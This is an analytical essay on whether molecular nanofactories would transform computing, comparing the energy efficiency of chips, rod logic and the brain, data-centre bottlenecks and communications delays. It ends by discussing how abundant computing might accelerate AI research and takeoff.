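*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that the least energy an ordinary CMOS chip could use per switch is between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. CMOS is the standard way of building chips from pairs of transistors. Today's transistors lose nearly all of their stored energy each time they switch, and they need to store far more than the Landauer limit, or random thermal motion would flip their bits.

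They then estimated how many times transistors switch in one arithmetic operation on four-bit numbers, a very short format that some AI software can use. A bare multiplier has about 300 transistors, and only about a tenth of them switch in each operation, which gives the low estimate of 30. Control circuits can add many more, so the high estimate is 3,000. Each time a transistor switches, it also charges a length of wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's length and the square of the voltage. In their model, the wires tend to use more energy than the transistors.

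Combining these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a typical error of about a factor of five in either direction. That is around 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022. Efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach the estimated limit in the mid-2040s.

The estimate leaves out reversible circuits, optical connections and materials such as carbon nanotubes. Assemblers might build all of these, so the limit applies to conventional chips, not to every electronic computer. Electronic nanocomputers are the most promising use of assemblers in computing, but their performance is the hardest to estimate because nobody has worked out a design in as much detail as for the mechanical ones.

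### Comparing them on one scale

Comparisons often go wrong because people count different things as operations. AI chips are rated in additions and multiplications, Drexler's processor in instructions, and Merkle and colleagues' design in movements of a lock. The length of the numbers also affects comparisons, because a multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers therefore takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying two 4-bit ones.

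NVIDIA rates Blackwell Ultra, released in 2025, at 15 million billion four-bit operations a second on 1,400 watts, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. On 16-bit numbers it is only slightly more efficient than the H100, so most of its efficiency gain over the H100 comes from using shorter numbers. A successor two or three times as efficient would hardly change the comparison with nanocomputers.

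Rod logic could beat the estimated energy limit for transistors by a much wider margin in AI chips than in general-purpose processors, where Drexler's 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per instruction is only three or four times better. A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy on control rather than arithmetic, and AI chips gain much of their efficiency by sharing control circuits among many multipliers. Rod-logic multipliers could share control circuits too. With 300 gates and eight bits to erase, each would use roughly 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for a four-bit multiplication, about 1/7,000 of the transistor limit. The same multiplier made from 300 locks would lose 7 × 10⁻²⁴ joules to friction.

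The speeds in the table assume the same cooling for every machine. An H100 sheds 700 watts through a face of about eight square centimetres. A one-centimetre cube that shed as much heat per square centimetre from all six sides could lose about 500 watts.

| Machine | What counts as one operation | Joules per operation | Operations per second in 1 cm³ with 500 watts of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 16-bit arithmetic | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
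| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 4-bit arithmetic | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Human brain | One signal at a synapse | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 10¹¹ to 10¹² |
| Estimated limit for transistors | 4-bit arithmetic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Rod-logic processor | One instruction | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Rod-logic multiplier | 4-bit multiplication | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10²² |
| Links and joints, friction only | 4-bit multiplication | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5 × 10²² |

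The brain's figures assume that it uses 20 watts and that its synapses pass on 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. By this count, the best AI chips are already about as efficient as the brain, although a synapse may do more work than a single multiplication each time it passes on a signal. The brain's figure in the last column is low because the brain runs slowly, giving off less than a fiftieth of a watt per cubic centimetre.

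In a small, well-cooled block, the two mechanical designs perform almost equally well, because heat limits the rods and space limits the locks. The locks use much less energy, which would matter most to someone with plenty of room and little power.

Chips cost more than the electricity to run them. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 chip cost about $30,000 in 2023, while running it for five years would take about $3,000 of electricity. If a nanofactory made the same chip for free, computing would be about 11 times cheaper. Any larger saving would have to come from cheaper electricity or more efficient computers.

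### Heat and distance

Without a limit on cooling, the rod-logic figures would be far higher. A solid cubic centimetre of Drexler's processors would carry out about 1.6 × 10²² instructions a second, but it would draw nearly a million watts, almost five times as much as Phoenix's whole nanofactory. With 500 watts of cooling, it could run at only about one two-thousandth of that rate. Drexler planned to pump coolant through a branching network of tiny channels at close to the speed of sound, which would remove far more heat than a cube's surface can. But the channels would take up room that processors could have used, and the pumps would need power.

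The locks would produce only about 0.4 watts of heat per cubic centimetre if friction were the only loss. With a clock that wasted 1 percent of its energy, they would produce about 3,000 watts, and they too would have to slow down. If one lock movement in a hundred erased a bit, the erasures alone would produce nearly 500 watts.

Moving data takes more energy than arithmetic even in today's chips. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it, so AI chips are designed to reuse each number many times. Drexler's processor holds only 10,000 bits, or a little over a kilobyte, and its power figure of 60 billionths of a watt excludes the power used by any larger memory.

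Assemblers could at least put memory right next to the processors. Freitas gives a density of ten million bits per cubic micrometre for memory made of rods, so a cubic centimetre would hold more than a billion gigabytes. Reaching distant data would be slow, though. A mechanical signal travels at about ten kilometres a second, so it would go ten micrometres in one clock cycle and take a thousand cycles to cross a centimetre. Light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle of an H100. A large mechanical computer would therefore need electrical or optical connections between its parts, or problems that split into many small, nearly independent pieces.

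### Thermal errors

A rod a nanometre wide shakes noticeably at room temperature, and a knob that shook out of place at the wrong moment would give a wrong answer. A processor with a million gates running at a billion cycles a second performs about 3 × 10²² gate operations a year. For it to make one error a year on average, the chance of error in each operation would have to be about 3 × 10⁻²³. By the same formula as for errors in placing atoms, a mistake would have to require about 52 *kT*, or 1.3 electronvolts, of energy.

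A stiff diamond structure can probably provide a barrier of that size, but this requirement makes the energy figures harder to achieve. If moving a gate stored 52 *kT* in its springs, the machine would have to recover all but one part in 16,000 of it to limit each gate's loss to Drexler's figure. Larger, slower parts would shake less in proportion to their size and lose less energy, but they would reduce the density and speed that make rod logic attractive. Computers can also use spare gates to correct errors, as they already do in memory, so thermal motion looks more likely to reduce the advantage than to remove it.

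### What chip makers have done since 1992

Chips have improved enormously since Drexler published his figures in 1992. Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. At those rates, it would have risen about 30,000-fold between 1992 and 2026. Chips have also become faster: no commercial processor could reach one billion cycles a second in 1992, and the H100 runs at 1.83 billion. Chips built without assemblers have therefore already achieved much of the improvement once expected from assemblers.

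Transistors are still far from atomic density. An H100 has 80 billion of them and uses about 10,000 square nanometres of chip for each, enough for about 1,600 rod gates side by side in a single layer. Transistors are also shrinking more slowly than before. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. The remaining case for assemblers in computing is therefore strongest for dense three-dimensional machines and reversible ones, which chip factories are least able to make.

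### Devices that laboratories can already build

A few kinds of electronic device need only a handful of atoms in exactly the right places. Researchers already make these with slow microscopes that can't build anything larger. In 2012 Michelle Simmons's group at the University of New South Wales made a transistor whose working part was a single phosphorus atom in silicon. It operated close to absolute zero.

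In 2018, Robert Wolkow's group at the University of Alberta built a logic gate by removing hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. This left pairs of bare sites, each pair sharing one electron that can move between the two sites. The electron's position stores a bit. Because electrons repel one another, when one moves, it pushes the electron in the next pair, so a signal passes along a row of pairs without current flowing through it. The group arranged such rows into a working OR gate.

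CBN's tools can also make pairs of bare sites, though not yet reliably enough for circuits. At the success rates that Barrera and colleagues measured, fewer than one in a hundred devices with ten pairs would come out right on the first attempt.

Slow atomic placement is probably better suited to making quantum computers, where a small number of well-placed atoms can be very useful. A phosphorus atom's nucleus can serve as a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, and the distances between atoms determine how strongly the qubits interact. Silicon Quantum Computing, which Simmons founded, reported an 11-qubit processor of this kind in 2025. Larger ones could greatly speed up certain calculations, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, but they would not make ordinary software run faster. Makers of these processors also rely on conventional chip-making for the wiring, which takes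 up far more space than the atoms.

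## Whether computing and communications would gain most

Nanofactories would probably change computing before any other industry, because a few kilograms of nanocomputers could do an enormous amount of work. It is less clear that computing would gain the most. Chips already improve quickly without assemblers. Data centres also need power, cooling and buildings, so even free copies of today's hardware would make computing only three or four times cheaper. Larger gains would require computers that use less energy. Communications networks could carry far more data, but the speed of light would still limit how soon it arrives.

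### Why computing might gain first

Computers pack a lot of value into very little matter. Yudkowsky guessed that about a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of power could run more uploads (working computer emulations of particular human brains) than a rival team had human researchers. Drexler's figures make this plausible. At 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per instruction, a megawatt would power about 1.7 × 10²² instructions a second. If a brain passes on 10¹⁵ signals a second and each takes 1,000 instructions to imitate, the megawatt could run about 17,000 brains at normal speed. The figure of 1,000 is only an assumption, and a faithful emulation might need far more. The processors would fill about one cubic centimetre, leaving nearly all of the cubic metre for memory and cooling.

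Other industries need much more material than chipmaking. Epoch AI estimates that chip plants supplied 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, for the devices of 2025. At about 128 grams each, these weigh some 430 tonnes. Replacing humanity's whole energy supply with Binder's lightweight solar film would take about 45 million tonnes, roughly 100,000 times as much. Nanofactories would therefore need about 17 more doublings to replace the energy supply than to match the world's advanced chip plants. Those doublings would take nine days at half a day each, or eight months at 15 days each. Computing's head start would therefore matter little if doubling were very fast.

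Chips also need precision more than most products do, because some misplaced atoms may stop a small transistor from working but not a wall or a water pipe. Cowie and colleagues at CBN name molecular-scale electronics, artificial lattices and semiconductor quantum devices as technologies that need control over single atoms. They suggest such devices could be about ten times faster and more energy-efficient than current ones. This is weak evidence about what a nanofactory would be best for, because CBN's slow microscope suits only products that need very few atoms.

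### Whether assemblers would make anything of great value

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle answer critics who say that assemblers would make nothing of great value because existing methods will improve until they can make everything people want. They reply that people undervalue products they have never used. Their clearest example is computers, which almost everyone has seen become more powerful as manufacturing improved. Chip makers add atoms of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. Ordinary methods scatter these atoms at random, and Freitas and Merkle say that placing each one exactly would make transistors work better. Merkle once had to explain this to the head of a government research organisation, who did not know whether such precision would help.

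The reply shows that better computers are valuable, which few people doubted, but not that building them requires assemblers. Chips have kept improving without assemblers, and chip makers have even reduced the dopant problem by reshaping transistors so that the part that switches needs hardly any dopants. Freitas and Merkle's second example, medicine, is probably stronger, because no obvious extension of existing methods leads to machines that can repair single cells.

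### Products that start further behind

Chip features are larger than the names "3-nanometre" and "5-nanometre" suggest. These are names for generations of manufacturing, and the gates of neighbouring transistors are still about 48 nanometres apart. This weakens one argument against putting computing first, that chip makers already work at a few nanometres and so have little room for improvement.

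A better argument is that chips will keep improving before assemblers arrive. The energy efficiency of AI hardware rises by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Ten more years at that rate would bring a 29-fold gain, so the efficiency gain left for assemblers would be 29 times smaller if they arrived in 2036 than if they arrived now.

Most other products improve more slowly, but not all of them have more room to improve. Good solar panels already turn more than a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so even a perfect design could produce only about four times as much. The larger gain would come from making panels lighter and cheaper. Individual carbon nanotubes are roughly ten times as strong for their weight as the best carbon fibre, but nobody can yet make long cables that keep this strength. Nanofactories could make the precision gearboxes that hold back robot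 production.

Medicine and weapons could change the most, because assemblers might do things in both fields that no current method can. But these changes would take longer than changes in computing. Medical machines would need years of testing in people, while a new computer can be used as soon as it runs correctly. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a country with self-copying machines would still have to design weapons, or some other means of control, and get them to work.

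Computing therefore has the most room to improve in work done per joule, but medicine has a better claim to gaining the most if the measure is what people could not get any other way.

### What limits data centres in 2026

An AI chip has three main components. Logic wafers contain the transistors that do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory supplies them with data, and advanced packaging joins the two with very dense wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory became scarcer. The three companies that make this memory have sold nearly all they can produce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

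Logic wafers have been easier to get, because designers of AI chips can outbid the makers of phones and PCs. In 2025 the four largest designers used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of that year, memory accounted for 63 percent of their spending on components and logic for 13 percent. An assembler that made only better transistors would have relieved the mildest of the three shortages. A nanofactory that built processors and memory as a single block could relieve all three.

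It would not relieve the shortage of electricity. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) describes slow grid connections and a shortage of gas turbines. Orders for the turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. Some American developers are planning their own gas power plants, but to keep the supply reliable they would have to build 30 to 70 percent more generating equipment than a data centre needs. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025.

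Cooling is also getting harder. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and the IEA compares the heat it must shed to the output of 30 gas boilers.

Data centres also take time to build. The large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. Killian's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (2026) reports a shortage of skilled construction workers, and Liu's *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (2026) lists immature technology and pressure on funding as further obstacles.

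Sources disagree about whether power or chips limit AI more. Morales (2026), reporting on IEA findings in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, calls power grids the real bottleneck, rather than AI chips. The newsletter upcurious, in *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, presents the opposite view, that companies with enough money can expand power and buildings more easily than chip supply because the supply chains are simpler. Both may be right if power is the tighter limit now but chip making is slower to expand. Cheap nanofactory chips would help much more if chip making is the main limit.

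### What cheap chips alone would buy

Suppose that a share *f* of the cost of computing becomes *s* times cheaper and the rest stays the same. A fixed budget then buys *S* times as much computing, where

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and normally use it for programs in which only some steps can run faster. Even if *s* is infinite, *S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

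Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computers and related hardware account for $30 billion of that, so their share of the cost, *f*, is 68 percent. If all this hardware were ten times cheaper, the same budget would buy 2.6 times as much computing. If it were free, the budget would buy 3.1 times as much.

Manufacturing the logic chips is a small part of that hardware cost. The research firm Bernstein, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, puts the chip foundry's share at 2.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a data centre. If nanofactories did only the foundry's work for free, the same budget would buy about 3 percent more computing capacity. Much of the rest of a chip's price goes to memory, packaging, design and the designer's profit.

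Hardware makes up a larger share of yearly costs than of construction costs, because servers need replacing sooner than buildings. Epoch AI counts 24 percent of the price of servers and 13 percent of the price of facilities as a cost each year. Applying these rates to the construction costs above, and adding electricity, puts hardware at about 75 percent of the yearly total. In Epoch AI's own yearly model, electricity is about 7 percent of the total.

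| What becomes cheaper | Share of cost (*f*) | Gain if ten times cheaper | Gain if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the logic chips | 3% of construction | 1.03 times | 1.03 times |
| All computer hardware | 68% of construction | 2.6 times | 3.1 times |
| All computer hardware | 75% of yearly cost | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| Everything except electricity | 93% of yearly cost | 6 times | 14 times |

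The elevenfold saving in the last section was too high because it counted only a chip and its electricity. Free hardware would bring a gain of three or four times, which is small compared with current growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months, so the gain would equal about a year of growth at that pace.

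When power is the scarce input, a chip's efficiency matters more than its price. A site with a fixed grid connection can't run more chips of the same kind, however cheap they are. Epoch AI estimates that the main processors draw about 41 percent of a site's power at its peak. The rest goes to other server parts, network equipment, cooling and electrical losses. If the processors used no energy, the site could do only 1.7 times as much work, or 2.3 times if the cooling shrank to match.

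Assemblers could let the same grid connection, cooling system and building support thousands of times as much computing, but only by making the whole computer more efficient, including its memory and internal links. This is the best reason to think that computing would gain enormously, because greater efficiency would get around several shortages at once. Greater efficiency probably wouldn't reduce the demand for electricity. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

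Nanofactories could also make solar film, cables and cooling equipment, which would relieve the other shortages directly. In that case computing would grow largely because energy and construction had grown.

### How many nanofactories equal a chip plant

Few companies can afford to make advanced chips. According to *Slowing Moore's Law*, a chip plant cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and in 2017 the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC expected its next one to cost $20 billion. A plant that expensive must make huge numbers of chips to pay for itself. Self-copying nanofactories would remove this barrier, so a country without a chip industry could start one with a single machine.

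By one published estimate, about 100 nanofactories would match the output of one chip plant, and a single factory and its copies would reach that number in about a week if they doubled every day. Seven doublings turn one factory into 128, so the week is right, but the 100 looks too high, at least by weight. A very large plant produces about 100,000 wafers a month, or about 150 tonnes a year. Phoenix's nanofactory would make 4 kilograms every three hours, or nearly 12 tonnes a year, so 13 of them would match the plant. About 37 would match the world's supply of advanced wafers. With daily doubling, reaching 13 factories would take only about three days less than reaching 100.

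Electricity supply would not limit the factories at this scale. A hundred of Phoenix's factories would draw about 20 megawatts, less than the 55 to 65 megawatts that *Slowing Moore's Law* cites for one chip plant.

But weight is a poor measure of computing. Most of a wafer is plain silicon supporting a very thin layer of transistors and wires, whereas a nanofactory could fill a block with working parts. If Phoenix's factory could make Drexler's processors, a single three-hour run would produce a solid 10.5-centimetre cube of them. Running them all at full speed would take about a gigawatt, as much as one of the largest data centres uses. More factories would be of little use until somebody found more power. Fast copying matters greatly for replacing the world's energy supply, but one full-sized nanofactory might be enough to transform computing.

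This assumes that somebody has designed a complete computer for the factory to build. Phoenix's factory works mainly in diamond, so it could not simply copy an NVIDIA chip, which contains silicon, copper and other elements. Engineers would have to develop carbon-based processors, memory and connections, and adapt software to run on them.

### Communications

A communications link has a bandwidth, which is the amount of data it carries each second, and a delay, which is how long each signal takes to arrive. More hardware can raise bandwidth almost without limit, but it can't reduce the delay below the distance divided by the speed of light.

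Adding links works much better than adding power. A channel that uses a range of frequencies *B* can carry at most

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *P*/*N*)

bits a second, where *P* is the power of the signal and *N* that of the noise. If the signal is 1,000 times stronger than the noise, doubling its power raises this limit by only about 10 percent, but laying a second identical fibre doubles it. Cheap manufacturing is well suited to adding links.

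Better links inside data centres would be valuable immediately. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that builders pack dozens of AI chips into each rack so that the chips can exchange data quickly. Wing VC's *The Structural Bottlenecks in the AI Data Center Supply Chain* lists laser components and indium phosphide, a material used in lasers, among the supplies that have run short. Nanofactories might make such parts cheaply. They could also shorten the links by making the whole computer smaller, which is the only way better hardware can greatly reduce delay.

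The table gives the shortest possible delays, ignoring the time equipment takes to process a signal. Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second in space and 200,000 in ordinary glass fibre.

| Path | Distance | Least one-way delay | Clock cycles of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a server rack | 2 metres | 10 billionths of a second | 18 |
| Across a large data centre | 500 metres | 2.5 millionths of a second | 4,600 |
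| London to New York by fibre | 5,570 km | 28 thousandths of a second | 51 million |
| London to New York by satellites 550 km up | About 7,150 km | 24 thousandths of a second | 44 million |
| Up to a geostationary satellite and back down | About 72,000 km | 240 thousandths of a second | 440 million |

Nanofactories would improve long-distance communication less than their low manufacturing costs suggest. Much of the cost of a new fibre route comes from digging trenches or laying cable on the seabed, which cheaper glass wouldn't change. Nanofactories could also make hollow fibres cheaper. These already exist and carry light at nearly its speed in a vacuum, but replacing solid glass fibres with them would cut the delay by no more than about a third.

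Satellites would benefit mainly from lighter, stronger materials, because each rocket could carry more satellites. They have to share a limited range of radio frequencies, but a larger fleet with narrower beams can reuse frequencies in many places at once. Satellites in low orbit that pass signals to one another by laser can also deliver them slightly faster than ordinary fibre on long routes, as the table shows.

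Sensors could become far more numerous. A billion sensors each sending 1,000 bits a second would produce a terabit a second, which a single modern optical fibre can carry. Getting the data out of each sensor would be harder. An antenna much smaller than its wavelength transmits radio waves very inefficiently, so microscopic sensors would need larger relays nearby. They would also need a source of power.

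Faster computers would make long-distance delays matter more. A signal takes at least 56 milliseconds to go from London to New York and back through ordinary fibre. To an upload thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, that would feel like more than nine minutes. Uploads that needed to work closely together would do better in the same building, even if bandwidth between cities cost almost nothing.

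## How more computing could start a takeoff

Abundant computing could start a takeoff by letting crude methods of building AI succeed, running copies of human minds at enormous speed, or accelerating AI systems' research on their own successors. Crude learning methods have already worked on ordinary chips, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain. By late 2026 one leading AI company was making progress about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of its own AI. Assemblers played no part in these advances, but they would matter more if a shortage of computing turned out to hold back AI research.

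### Brute-force AI

Brute-force AI uses enormous computing power for search, simulated evolution or simple learning methods, and building it takes little understanding of intelligence. Omohundro said in his talk *Self-Improving AI: Designing 2030* (2007), given at a Foresight Institute meeting, that nanotechnology able to copy itself would make such AI possible. He expected whichever of AI and nanotechnology came first to bring the other within a few years. If nanotechnology came first, people could use the new computers to model the human brain directly. If AI came first, it could solve the remaining problems in developing nanotechnology. He based his estimates of computing power on Drexler's rod-logic processor. Ten billion of these processors would need about a kilowatt and, spaced out for cooling, would take up the volume of a sugar cube. He estimated that this cube would outperform all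 the world's computers of 2007 combined and cost a few cents.

In 2008, Yudkowsky expected that somebody would use nanocomputers to brute-force an AI that did not share human values, and that the world would end soon afterwards. One reader doubted that any realistic amount of computing would be enough. Another pointed out that IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer already matched average estimates of the brain's computing power, and concluded that the missing piece was software.

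The doubters were right that more computing power helps little with exhaustive search. Omohundro gave the example of a computer that recognises a picture by trying every possible scene in a graphics program until one reproduces it. If describing a scene takes just 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible scenes. A computer the size of a sugar cube that tested 10¹⁹ scenes per second would need 4,000 years to try them all. A computer a million times as powerful could search descriptions only 20 bits longer in the same time.

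Simulated evolution looks nearly as hopeless. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that repeating the evolution of animal brains would take around 10⁴¹ operations. With all the power humanity now uses, Drexler's processors would need about 10,000 years to do this, and H100 chips would need about 120 million years.

Copying a brain or training a network takes far less computing than a blind search, because the brain or the training data supplies most of the structure that the search would have to find. Training a leading recent AI model took 10²⁶ operations or more. The sugar cube could do 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

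AI developers took the learning route, training large networks to predict text and then to solve problems. They used chips that manufacturers print with light. Developers still can't explain how these networks do most of what they do, so computing did replace a good deal of understanding. Omohundro had allowed for this outcome, since he expected ordinary machines to match the brain's power by 2020 or 2030 and thought that would be enough for brute force.

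### How much came from computing and how much from better methods

AI improved because developers had more computing and also found better ways to use it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, while the computing used to train them grew about ten million-fold over a decade. The two gains multiply, and on a logarithmic scale computing contributed a little over 60 percent of the total and better methods the rest.

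Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from better algorithms and from more computing are hard to separate. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed to perform as well. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The exception was the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing, so it became more valuable every year as computing budgets rose.

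When the researchers extrapolated to the amounts of computing used in 2023, switching from LSTMs to an early Transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. Training models on a better balance of size and data cut it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 percent of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct. The factor of 352 is uncertain because the experiments used networks with at most 29 million adjustable values, thousands of times fewer than the largest models of 2023 had. If it is roughly right, a developer with nanocomputers but only LSTMs would see a 1,500-fold hardware advantage shrink to about fourfold against a rival with chips and Transformers.

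Recent progress owes more to new methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *METR Time Horizons*, both time horizons and the computing used for training historically grew three- to fourfold a year. In 2024 and 2025, time horizons grew much faster, while computing costs grew no faster than before. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, time horizons would be about ten times as long as under the old trend. But reasoning models use more computing for each answer, so they made cheap computing more valuable.

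### Human minds on fast hardware

In 2008 Yudkowsky described how brain copies, or uploads, like those Drexler had proposed in the "Thinking Machines" chapter of *Engines of Creation* might start a takeoff. In his scenario, nanofactories and nanocomputers already exist and several countries are racing to make uploads. One country gets research-capable uploads a day before its rivals and sets them to work on improving uploads.

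| Hour | Speed compared with a person | Time the uploads experience | What they achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times | 1.1 years | Repair some of their faults and run ten times faster |
| 2 | 100,000 times | 11 years | Run ten times faster again |
| 3 | 1 million times | 114 years | Begin to raise their own intelligence |

Yudkowsky did not really expect this scenario, which depends on nanocomputers arriving before uploads. He thought that if uploads came first, the earliest ones might run at a hundredth of human speed, which would give nobody a sudden advantage.

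These speeds would also be hard to reach, even with nanocomputers. Under the earlier assumptions, the megawatt that could run 17,000 uploads at normal speed could run fewer than two at 10,000 times normal speed. A single upload running at a million times normal speed would need about 60 megawatts. Clock speed is another limit. A nerve pulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so at 10,000 times normal speed Drexler's mechanical processor would have 100 clock cycles to simulate it. At a million times normal speed it would have only one, so the third hour would probably require electronic nanocomputers.

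Faster thinking does not speed up the parts of research that have to wait for something else. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether uploads would get results from a particle accelerator any sooner. If a tenth of a project's time goes on physical experiments, even infinitely fast thinkers would still need a tenth of the original time to finish it. Research on uploads would be held up less, because the test subject is software. At 10,000 times normal speed, researchers could watch a week of an altered upload's life in one minute, though they would still need computing to run the upload.

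### AI systems that do research

AI systems that aren't copies of people can also speed up research. In the same chapter, Drexler distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. He expected technical AI to transform engineering even if it could never pass for a person in conversation.

The best measurement of this so far comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing records and staff surveys at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024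 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Improvement on tasks with clear answers may also overstate improvement on messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even so, the estimate surprised some well-informed forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had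 expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The redacted part would have been the most useful for judging whether much better computers would speed up progress further.

### Whether scarce computing holds AI research back

AI researchers need computing to test their ideas. If AI supplied a thousand times as much research labour but the amount of computing stayed the same, most of the new ideas might have to wait to be tested. Alternatively, better researchers might learn more from each experiment and need fewer of them.

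Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the disagreement with a production function, a formula for how much research effort *F* a company gets from research computing *K* and labour *L*:

*F* = (*γK*^*r* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *γ* is the weight on computing, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing to labour by *σ* percent. When *σ* is above 1, computing and labour are substitutes. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the result. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*).)

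The table shows what this means for research effort when computing and labour have equal weight and both start at 1.

| Change | Research effort if *σ* = 2.58 | Research effort if *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour, same computing | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times the labour, same computing | 330 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times the labour, 10 times the computing | 350 | 20 |
| 1,000 times the labour, 1,000 times the computing | 1,000 | 1,000 |

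If *σ* is 0.5, extra labour can at most double research effort. Once AI labour is plentiful, ten times as much computing raises research effort tenfold if *σ* is 0.5, but by only about 7 percent if *σ* is 2.58. Assemblers would therefore matter far more if computing and labour are complements.

Whitfill and Wu then ask when AI could set off an intelligence explosion without any new hardware. In their model, the quality of methods *A* improves at the rate

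d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

where *θ* is a constant. If *φ* is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. If *λ* is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. Better methods let the same computers run more AI researchers, so *L* grows with *A*. When *σ* is above 1, growth becomes explosive if *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1, which they consider possible. When *σ* is below 1, the fixed amount of computing puts a ceiling on *F*, and growth becomes explosive only if *φ* alone is greater than 1. They find that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

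To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu compared wages, staff numbers, computing prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used so much more of it that the estimate was 2.58, which makes computing and staff strong substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to staff. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing, they estimated *σ* at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

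Neither estimate is very reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it fixes the number of large experiments a company can run.

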